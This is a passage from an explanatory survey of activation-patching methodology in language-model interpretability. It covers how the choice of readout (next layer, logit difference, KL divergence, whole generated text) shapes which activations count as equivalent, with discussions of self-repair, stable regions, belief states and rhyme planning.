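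Murphy compared 80 pairs of texts that differed in one noun. Random projections to 64 dimensions kept about a tenth of the difference between the texts in a pair, and most heads' key projections kept about as much. Seven heads kept clearly more, and earlier work had linked six of them to induction, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The noise and the fine-tuning change the model, so these figures only approximate what the original heads can distinguish.

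In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) looked for approximate null spaces in three Llama models and one Qwen3 model. They studied massive activations, a handful of coordinates in the residual stream that grow far larger than the rest and stay large through most of the network. For each coordinate, they compared the squared length of the matching column in a reading matrix with the average for all columns. Their score is 0.5 for an average column and approaches 1 as the column's length approaches zero.

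In the value matrices, the typical massive coordinate scored between 0.70 and 0.78 at the layer where its score was highest. A score of 0.78 means that the column's squared length is 28% of the average. These matrices therefore weaken the massive coordinates but don't hide them, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' "read-blindness" is a strong term for the effect. Attention and MLP blocks also keep adding to the same coordinates. If the target is the full residual vector, the distance between two activations may therefore depend mostly on coordinates that later components give little weight.

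### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a component, later components often compensate, so the output may barely change even though the removed component contributed a lot to it. Taking the next layer as the target captures the change before most of this compensation takes place.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top token. The direct effect is the change when all other layers keep their original outputs, and the total effect is the change when later layers recompute theirs.

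For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer could also disrupt later ones. Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to raise the token's logit by more than before. Late MLPs that normally lower that logit also lowered it by less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, where the relationship was strongest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed.

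If removing a layer would directly lower a logit by 1, but later layers restore 70% of that drop, the logit falls by 0.3. An output target with a tolerance of 0.5 logits would therefore treat the original activation and its replacement as having the same effect. Using the next residual vector as the target would usually distinguish them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text. They again found self-repair, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it needs no backup component, because it comes from the final LayerNorm. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. This accounted for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average,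 which they treat as a rough indication.

Self-repair can also reverse the ranking of components in a circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and backup heads take over if the name movers fail. Patching the name movers alone had an effect of 0.14 on the difference between the two names' logits, while patching the backups alone had an effect of 0.74, which makes the backups look more important.

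Vaidyanathan and colleagues then held some downstream components at their original values during the patch so that they could not compensate. The effect, averaged over many choices of held components, was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

The method's benefits were less consistent when they used it to find circuits for five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Holding every eligible downstream component fixed made the circuits score worse on all three measures in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, the circuits were more specific to the task but preserved less of the model's performance when kept and did less damage when removed. One likely reason is that the tests let the rest of the network respond freely, which favours circuits chosen under the same conditions.

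### Cost and excess detail

Using the next layer as the target takes little computation. Finding a head's null space requires one matrix factorisation, whereas patching every head and measuring the output took Vaidyanathan and colleagues 97 minutes on their slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B. The result also holds for every prompt, not just those tested, because a head computes the same query, key and value from any two normalised inputs that differ by a vector in its null space. Finally, because the target comes early, it preserves intermediate steps that self-repair could hide at the output.

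The guarantee covers only that head, which is not a complete cut. Using the full residual vector as the target instead makes the classes tiny again and keeps distinctions that the model later discards. Feature dictionaries trained on local reconstruction have a similar weakness.

The image classifiers of Behrmann and colleagues show how much irrelevant detail a network can carry. With the Lipschitz constraint, their residual layers provably never map two different activations to the same output. Yet the constrained network sorted photographs into ten categories with an error rate of 6.78%, compared with 6.69% for the same architecture without the constraint. With the next layer as the target, each activation in these residual layers was in its own class, although the task required only ten classes.

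## Taking the next-token output as the target

Using the next-token output as the target usually gives larger classes of equivalent activations than using the next layer. A study still has to choose a readout, such as the full distribution, the difference between two logits or just the top token, because each one groups activations differently.

### The shape of the classes for each readout

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how the readouts differ. The table compares four outputs, with the KL divergence measured from the first.

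| Logits | First logit minus second | Probability of first token | Top token | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.665 | First | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 1 | 0.665 | First | 0 |
| (2, 1, 5) | 1 | 0.047 | Third | 2.21 |
| (4, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.936 | First | 0.33 |

The first two outputs have the same distribution, because adding a constant to every logit does not affect the softmax. The third has the same difference between the first two logits, so a study that compares only this difference would put it in the same class. But raising the third logit from 0 to 5 divides the probabilities of the first two tokens by about 14, and the first token's falls from 0.665 to 0.047. The fourth output keeps the top token but changes the difference. Outputs with the same full distribution therefore always have the same logit difference and the same top token, but a match on either of these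 does not guarantee a match on the other.

If we plot the three logits as a point in space, the outputs with the same distribution as (2, 1, 0) form a line. Those with the same difference between the first two logits form a plane, and those with the same top token fill a wedge covering a third of the space.

Activations have similar classes in more dimensions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied Qwen2-0.5B, which has 896 numbers in its residual stream and 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose we patch the stream at the last position of one prompt:

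- Full distribution: agreement imposes 151,935 equations on 896 unknowns, so the class is usually a single point. It can be a thin curve or surface if the final normalisation discards something, as LayerNorm discards the mean.
- Logit difference: agreement is one equation, which usually leaves a surface with 895 dimensions. The same is true of the probability of a single token.
- Top token: agreement is a set of inequalities. If one token is ahead by some margin, it stays ahead after any small enough change to the activation, so the class is a region with volume.

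Each additional prompt adds an equation. Requiring the same logit difference on 100 prompts usually leaves a 796-dimensional set of activations, and requiring it on 896 or more usually leaves isolated points. The top-token classes also shrink, but they keep nonzero volume for any finite set of prompts. Adding a tolerance to any continuous readout makes the same-effect relation non-transitive.

Studies often report a single number for each patched run, its KL divergence from one reference run. Two patched runs can have the same divergence from the reference and still produce different distributions. For example, the logits (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) give distributions that are equally far from uniform but favour different tokens. To test whether two activations give the same distribution, an experimenter has to measure the divergence between the outputs of the two patched runs.

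### How the readout changes what patching finds

Much of the debate about readouts dates from 2023 and 2024, when researchers were mostly patching GPT-2 and other models with at most a few billion parameters.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the subject, restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at one token position, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. Earlier work had suggested that the model retrieves the fact at the subject's last token. The table shows the total effect of patching at that token divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

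| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters more than the middle tokens under both kinds of corruption when the metric is probability. When the metric is logit difference, the last token matters only slightly more if another subject replaces the original, and the middle tokens matter more if the corruption is noise. A study using only probability would have found much stronger support for the earlier hypothesis.

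One likely reason for such gaps is that probability responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same addition raises a probability of 0.27 to 0.73, but raises 0.002 only to 0.015. Two components that make the same change to the logits can therefore look very different in importance.

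Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer, because it cannot fall below zero. The GPT-2 small circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John" includes two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time in a corrupted run and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. At a starting probability of 0.03, even lowering the logit by 2 reduces the probability by only 0.026. The cutoff for detection was −0.027, and one of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads when they measured the effect with either logit difference or KL divergence.

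Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it, since they help the model predict a name but not choose between the two. It is also roughly linear in the final residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the difference usually does so regardless of what other components contribute. The logit difference also captures partial effects that the top token can miss. If several components together push an answer into first place, measuring only the top token may attribute the change solely to the component that takes the answer over the threshold.

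However, a patch can raise the logit difference just by breaking the model. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3 logits in the clean run and trails by 3 in the corrupted run. A patch that makes all the logits equal moves the difference from −3 to 0. Researchers usually rescale the effect so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. The patch then scores 0.5, as if it had restored half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately. They also suggest computing several readouts, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

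Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer KL divergence. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, removing a connection if doing so raises the divergence from the original model's output by less than a set threshold. KL divergence can be used for any next-token task because it doesn't require choosing which answers to compare. It is also never negative, so a circuit cannot score better than the original model.

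A circuit's logit difference can be higher or lower than the model's. In one run of an early version of the algorithm, the logit difference of the remaining network varied between 1.5 and 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the circuit that researchers had found by hand. If the algorithm is set to match the full model's value, it may keep a component when the remaining network's value is lower but discard the same component when the network's value is higher. The resulting circuit then depends on the order in which the algorithm tests connections.

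Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the "least flawed" metric they tried, but on a task of completing Python documentation, the algorithm recovered the known circuit better with a metric designed for the task. Heimersheim and Nanda add that KL divergence tracks a lot of variation in the output that may be unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### Logit difference and directional KL in refusal steering

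The choice of readout makes little difference in some settings. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied refusal steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream at every position to make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. They looked for the connections that carry the vector's effect to the output. Their main readout was the logit of the steered model's top token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top token.

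Because steering changes the whole distribution, they checked this readout against a directional KL measure:

m = KL(P_unsteered ‖ P_patched) − KL(P_steered ‖ P_patched).

The measure rises as the patched output moves away from the unsteered distribution and towards the steered one. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits found with the two readouts recovered similar shares of the steering effect.

Some algebra shows why they can agree. Write z(t) for the patched logit of token t. When we expand the two divergences, the terms that involve only the steered and unsteered distributions are constant. The softmax's normalising term appears in both divergences and cancels, because each distribution sums to 1. This leaves

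m = constant + Σ (P_steered(t) − P_unsteered(t)) · z(t),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Directional KL is therefore a weighted logit difference. If the steered model puts nearly all its probability on one token and the unsteered model puts nearly all of its probability on another, the weights are close to 1 and −1 for those tokens and close to 0 for the rest. The result is then almost the ordinary logit difference. Refusal may fit this condition at some positions, since models tend to refuse with a small set of stock phrases such as "I cannot".

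The agreement doesn't show that the logit difference captures the whole distribution, because directional KL is also a single number and can miss the same changes. In the three-token example, if the steered distribution is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the unsteered one is (0.1, 0.9, 0), then m is a constant plus 0.8 times the difference between the first two logits, so (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) are still in the same class. Raising the third logit adds 2.66 nats to both divergences, and the two increases cancel.

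Plain KL divergence from the unsteered distribution would count those 2.66 nats as an effect. Cheng and colleagues note that plain KL can give high importance to a connection that moves the output away from both distributions. This is a reason to prefer the directional measure when studying what produces the steered behaviour, but ignoring the change would be a mistake when asking whether two activations have the same effect on the output.

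Their data also show how much the readout can affect the grouping. They compared steered and unsteered runs of Gemma 2 2B at 153,896 positions in the model's replies. The top tokens differed at 26% of these positions, so the two runs would count as equivalent at the other 74% under a top-token readout. The KL divergence between the runs was below 1 nat at about 80% of positions and below 5 nats at about 98%.

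### Stable regions in the residual stream

Counting equations gives the shape of the exact classes, but only experiments can show whether trained models map many different activations to nearly the same output. Janiak and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in their last word. They recorded the residual stream at that word after the first layer and took 50 points on the straight line from the first prompt's activation to the second's. They patched each point into the first prompt's run and measured how far the final-layer activation, which determines the logits, moved.

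One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. The model's top predictions for the two prompts are "quiet" and "a", and the difference between their logits changed in a similar way. Janiak and colleagues use the term "stable regions" for the parts where the output hardly changes.

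Training produces these regions. In randomly initialised models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the line. The change became more abrupt as training progressed, and was more abrupt in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A path that crossed a single boundary between regions could switch hundreds or thousands of gates inside the MLPs on or off. Many differences inside the network therefore have little effect on its output.

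For similar prompts, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. The curves are weak evidence for this. Each one plots the change as a fraction of its final value, so the curves show no sharp boundary between the two activations but don't show whether the total change is small.

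A stable region is also not strictly a class, because the output still changes slightly within it. Activations in the same region may share a top token or produce outputs within a tolerance, but their full next-token distributions would normally still differ.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, traced the flat parts, or plateaus, to particular components of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the boundaries sharper with each layer between the patch and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus entirely, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without LayerNorm. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau at all, so an experimenter can't assume there is a sharp boundary between a given pair of activations.

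The gradual sharpening suggests that the number of layers before the target matters, even when the target is still inside the network. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which the part of the disturbance along a vector added to the residual stream shrank exponentially over the following layers, and the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1. Both measures could exaggerate the recovery, since the disturbance might move into other directions, and cosine similarity can rise just because later layers add large, similar vectors to both streams.

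Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in several other model families but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. The discrepancy may be due to a difference in method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the network passed a threshold.

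They also measured the shape of the plateaus by comparing single directions, some of which represented a concept such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two. They summarised the results with an exponent p, after adjusting for how sensitive the model was to each direction. A p of 2 means the plateau ends at the same distance along a mixture as along a single direction, and a higher p means it extends further along the mixture. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. For concept directions, p also stayed above 2 when the readout was the KL divergence between output distributions.

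The effect is consistent but small. For two directions to which the model is equally sensitive, an exponent of 2.30 means that an equal mixture has to go about 5% further than either direction alone to have the same effect, measured by the sine of the angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as a sign that models suppress small errors while remaining sensitive to meaningful features. They acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the range that ordinary inputs produce.

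They first tried to use one threshold for every direction but gave up, because sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. In some directions the divergence never reached the threshold, while in others it passed the threshold at very small angles. Any fixed tolerance on the KL divergence would therefore merge activations that are far apart in some directions and separate ones that are close together in others.

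### Effects that appear only in later tokens

Even the full next-token distribution misses effects that appear only in later tokens, such as those carried by the patched position's keys and values. A circuit found with this target can therefore omit a component that prepares information for later tokens, even if that component strongly affects the rest of the text.

Cheng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by feeding the model a fixed reply, measuring how steering changes the prediction of each next token, and averaging the results. This can detect effects that a single measurement at the end of the prompt would miss. However, if a patch makes the model begin with "Sure" instead of "I", the measurements at later positions still follow the fixed reply rather than the text that the patched model would go on to write.

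## Taking the whole generated sequence as the target

When the target is the whole generated sequence, two activations have the same effect only if the model would generate the same texts with the same probabilities after either one. This target includes the later effects that a next-token readout misses. However, there are too many possible texts to compare them all, so researchers either follow one fixed text or take samples.

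### Stepwise and joint divergence

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) notes that almost all work on circuits has used tasks with a one-token answer, and defines two measures for longer outputs. Both compare the original model's distribution over texts, P, with the patched model's distribution, Q. Let t₁ to tₙ be the tokens that follow the prompt.

The stepwise measure needs an expected text s, such as the correct answer to an addition problem. At each position, both models receive the prompt and the part of s that comes before that position, whatever they would have written themselves. The measure adds up the next-token divergences:

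stepwise = Σᵢ KL(P(tᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) ‖ Q(tᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)).

The joint measure compares the distributions over complete texts:

joint = KL(P(t₁ … tₙ) ‖ Q(t₁ … tₙ)).

The chain rule breaks the joint measure into steps. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of P/Q for the text is a sum with one term per token. Averaging this sum over the texts that the original model writes gives, for two tokens,

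joint = KL(P(t₁) ‖ Q(t₁)) + Σ P(t₁) · KL(P(t₂ | t₁) ‖ Q(t₂ | t₁)),

where the sum runs over all possible first tokens. Each further token adds a similar term, averaged over everything that could come before it.

For example, suppose that a model writes two tokens, each of which is H or T. Token 1 is a fair coin toss in both state A and state B. Token 2 copies token 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. The next-token divergence is 0, because token 1 has the same distribution in both states. After either first token, the divergence for token 2 is

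0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 ln 9,

or about 1.76 nats, so this is also the joint divergence. Looking at token 2 on its own would not reveal the difference, since it is H half the time in both states. The states differ only in how the two tokens are related.

The stepwise divergence along the text HH is also 1.76 nats, but it doesn't always match the joint divergence. If the states differed only when token 1 is T, the stepwise divergence along HH would be 0, while the joint divergence would be 0.88 nats because half of all texts begin with T. The stepwise divergence can also give too much weight to a rare case. If the original model generates the first token of the expected text with probability 0.001, a difference after that token counts in full towards the stepwise divergence, but the joint divergence multiplies it by 0.001.

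Sun used the stepwise measure to find circuits in Gemma 2 2B for 64 kinds of addition problem, grouped by the number of digits in each operand. The measure suits addition because each problem has one correct answer, which can serve as the expected text. A request for a story has no single correct answer, so a stepwise score would depend on which story the experimenter chose.

### Estimating the joint divergence by sampling

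The stepwise measure needs only one run of the original model and one of the patched model, because a transformer computes its predictions at every position of a given text at once. Calculating the joint measure exactly would require a separate prediction after every possible beginning. Qwen2-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so there are 151,936 possible beginnings for the second token and about 23 billion for the third.

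To avoid this, the experimenter can sample texts from the original model and average ln(P/Q) over them. The estimate is unbiased, but it can vary a lot between samples. In the coin example, a sampled text gives 2.20 nine times out of ten and −2.20 otherwise, although the true divergence is 1.76 and a divergence can't be negative.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes using the sampled texts only to supply the contexts. At each position in a text, the experimenter calculates the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, then adds up the divergences. The estimate is still unbiased and varies less between samples. In the coin example, every sampled text gives exactly 1.76. This adds little computation, because the models already calculate a probability for every token at each step.

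Sampling can still miss rare differences. If two states have different effects only after an opening that the model writes once in 10,000 samples, 1,000 samples have about a 90% chance of missing it.

The direction of the divergence matters too, because Sun's measure averages over texts from the original model. Suppose the original model writes a threat once in a million replies and a patch raises this to one in a hundred. The divergence from the original to the patched model is about 0.01 nats. In the other direction it is about 0.08 nats, because the average is then over the patched model's replies, which contain more threats.

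An experimenter who tests many patches against the original model can use the same sampled texts for all of them. Grouping activations by their effects takes more work because it requires comparing patched runs with one another. For 1,000 activations, this would require 1,000 sets of texts and nearly a million ordered pairs. Running every activation on one shared set of texts and comparing the next-token distributions at each step takes less compute. This is the stepwise measure with many texts instead of one, and it can detect only the differences that appear along those texts.

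Any tolerance should account for the length of the text, because the joint divergence adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.1 nats over 10 tokens and 5 nats over 500.

### The decoding rule is part of the target

The text a model generates depends on its next-token probabilities and on the decoding rule used to pick each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces one text per prompt. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two activations can therefore be equivalent under one decoding rule but not under another.

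Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in another, and otherwise answers "No". Greedy decoding gives "Yes" in both states, but sampling gives "No" four times as often in the second.

The coin example shows the opposite case, in which two states have the same next-token distribution but different greedy continuations. If greedy decoding breaks the tie at token 1 by choosing H, state A produces HH and state B produces HT.

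Greedy decoding can also make a tiny difference look large. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, a patch that swaps these values changes the next-token distribution by less than 0.00001 nats. But it changes which token the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then be completely different.

Many applications sample at a chosen temperature, dividing the logits by it before applying the softmax. Changing from one positive temperature to another does not change which activations are exactly equivalent, because the original probabilities can be recovered from the adjusted ones, but it does change the size of the divergence. At a temperature of 0.5, the copying probabilities in the coin example become about 0.988 and 0.012, and the joint divergence rises from 1.76 to 4.29 nats.

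Some decoding rules also exclude improbable tokens, for instance by sampling only from the 50 most probable. This can create larger classes, because two activations may differ only in how they divide probability among the excluded tokens. The maximum length has a similar effect. If the model in the coin example stopped after one token, states A and B would be equivalent.

### Continuations that separate two states

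Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two prefixes lead to the same state only if the same continuations are valid after both. Vafa and colleagues use this idea to show why a model can do well on next-token tests without tracking the state at all.

Consider a version of Connect-4 in which a board is described only by the number of disks in each of its seven columns, and a model that picks a column at random regardless of the board. Its move is certain to be legal as long as no column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. The model therefore passes a next-move test on more than 99% of boards, despite having no information about them.

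Extending the target a few moves further ahead hardly helps. On the same board, any two positions with fewer than 100 disks in every column have the same legal sequences for the next 900 moves, so a target made up of those sequences would put all these positions in one class.

Vafa and colleagues divide the continuations of two positions into an interior and a boundary. The interior contains the sequences that are legal from both positions. The boundary contains those that are legal from one position and become illegal from the other only at the last move. For the pair of boards described earlier, the boundary includes sequences of up to 30 moves, but the interior is so large that an experimenter who tries long continuations at random could easily miss the boundary.

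They therefore test models at the boundary directly, in two ways:

- Compression: two histories lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: two histories lead to different states, and the model should allow the continuations that separate them after only the correct history.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But the models did poorly on the boundary tests. The street maps reconstructed from their output contained streets with impossible orientations, and their route-finding broke down when they had to take detours.

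An experimenter could run the same tests on patched activations by checking whether two of them allow the same continuations. This is difficult with ordinary text for two reasons. First, a language model gives every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues have to set a minimum probability for a token to count as allowed, and the classes depend on that threshold. Second, finding the boundary requires knowing the rules of the domain, which is possible for a board game or a map but not for most writing.

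### Belief states

Belief states extend this idea from which continuations are possible to how probable they are. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates the tokens. At each step it is in one of several hidden states, and it emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state, and it determines the probability of every continuation.

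Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose that the observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 01, the observer can be sure that the random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The two histories lead to these probabilities for the next two tokens:

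| History | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both histories have the same next-token distribution, in which the next token is 0 half the time. But the token after that is always 0 in the first row and only a quarter of the time in the second. A model that discarded the difference between the histories because it did not affect the next token would make a worse prediction one step later.

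Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep such distinctions by training a transformer on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their XOR. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. They recorded the residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to predict the belief state from it.

The regression succeeded when it used the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues then measured the distances between the belief states that the regression recovered. These distances closely matched the true distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token distributions much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that was not needed to predict the next token.

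The regression failed when it used only the final layer, which had lost some of the distinctions between belief states. This makes sense because the final layer's output at a given position affects only the next token. Patching the final residual vector will therefore give the same classes under the next-token and sequence targets. The two targets can give different classes only when the patch is earlier in the network.

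The regression also failed on every other single layer, so the information was spread across several. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on next-token prediction does not force a transformer to store a complete belief state in one vector. The model can use attention to look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so training does not push it to summarise the past at each step. Patching a single vector may therefore change only part of what the model has stored about the future.

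This evidence comes from probes, which can show that activations contain information but not that the model uses it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the predictions. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Their processes were much simpler than natural language, with three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens.

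The choice of process also matters. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the belief about each part of the process corresponds one-to-one with that part's next-token distribution, so those experiments cannot show whether a model keeps more information than the next token requires.

### Interventions on belief states

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed the belief states inside six open-weight language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They prompted the language models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, so the language models had to work out the process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process.

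They then fitted a regression in the other direction, from belief states to activations. This let them replace the activation at the last 1, 5 or 10 positions with one that represented a different belief state, or shift it towards that state. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied. The patched predictions were nearly as accurate as the original model's, and sometimes more accurate. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

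Balcells and colleagues measured the KL divergence only at the final position, so these results show that the activations affect the next token, but not that they affect anything later. A belief state determines the next-token distribution, so the patch could have worked entirely by changing that distribution.

Balcells and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the belief state without changing the next-token probabilities. For example, in the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, moving from the belief after 01 to the belief after 10 would leave those probabilities unchanged. In processes with three hidden states and two tokens, the belief state can always move in at least one direction without changing them, because it has two free numbers and the next-token distribution has only one.

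When they made these changes in the second half of the network, the changes generally persisted through later layers. Changes in earlier layers often disappeared, which suggests self-repair. This pattern held in the Qwen and Llama models but not in Gemma. However, they detected the changes with probes in later layers and did not measure the model's predictions for later tokens. They acknowledge that whether the extra information affects those predictions "remains unresolved". A direct test would be to make the same kind of change, feed the model more tokens and check whether its later predictions shift as the new belief state implies.

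Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, also measured the effect of patching only on the next token. They trained transformers on sequences from interacting agents and patched the belief about one agent at a time. In their main experiment, this removed about 98% of the divergence between the model's next-token predictions and those implied by the new belief.

### Planned rhymes

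Rhyming poetry offers a test in natural language, because a poet may choose the last word of a line before writing the rest of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a rhyming line that ends in "rabbit". They used a transcoder, a separate network trained to break a model's computation into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

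Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed some of the features.

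A next-token readout at the newline would measure the first word of the line, but the planned rhyme word comes at the end. The readout could therefore treat two activations as equivalent when they lead to different rhymes, or as different when they change only how the line begins.

Jacopin ran similar tests on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the newline. Adding a feature for a new word there made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention's direct effect lasted only one token, and the rhyme six words later did not change.

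The choice of features could explain this result, because Jacopin chose features that tend to make the model write a particular word immediately. A second test avoided this problem by patching the entire residual stream at the newline, in every layer, with values from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The model switched to the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 1.4%, so it does not rule out a weak plan.

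Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested larger models and found a clear gap between what probes detect and what patching shows. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the newline. The probes worked better in larger models, and the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models had more information about the rhyme at the newline than at the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui then patched the newline with an activation from a couplet with a different rhyme, let the model write the line, and counted how often it used the new rhyme.

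Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly. Patching its newline activation at layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 sampled lines for each. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, patching the newline had almost no effect. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. So if the readout is the rhyme of the finished line, two newline activations from couplets with different rhymes would usually fall in the same class in these models, even though a probe can tell them apart.

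In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that move information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, while patching all five redirected the rhyme in 46% of lines. A circuit search that tested one head at a time would have missed them, even with the finished line as its target.

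A plan could also influence the words leading up to the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered a model's rhyming features and measured how many tokens the new line shared with the original before diverging. Changing the decoding rule can also make lines diverge, so the paper compared the steered lines with unsteered samples at a temperature of 1. Steering changed the line no more than sampling did in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but it changed the line more in models with 8 and 14 billion, even with greedy decoding.

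Jacopin identifies these as Qwen3 models, the same family in which Ma and Rui found almost no effect at the newline. The results are compatible if the larger Qwen3 models prepare for a rhyme without storing it at the newline. The two results also come from different readouts, one recording where the line first changes and the other recording how it ends.

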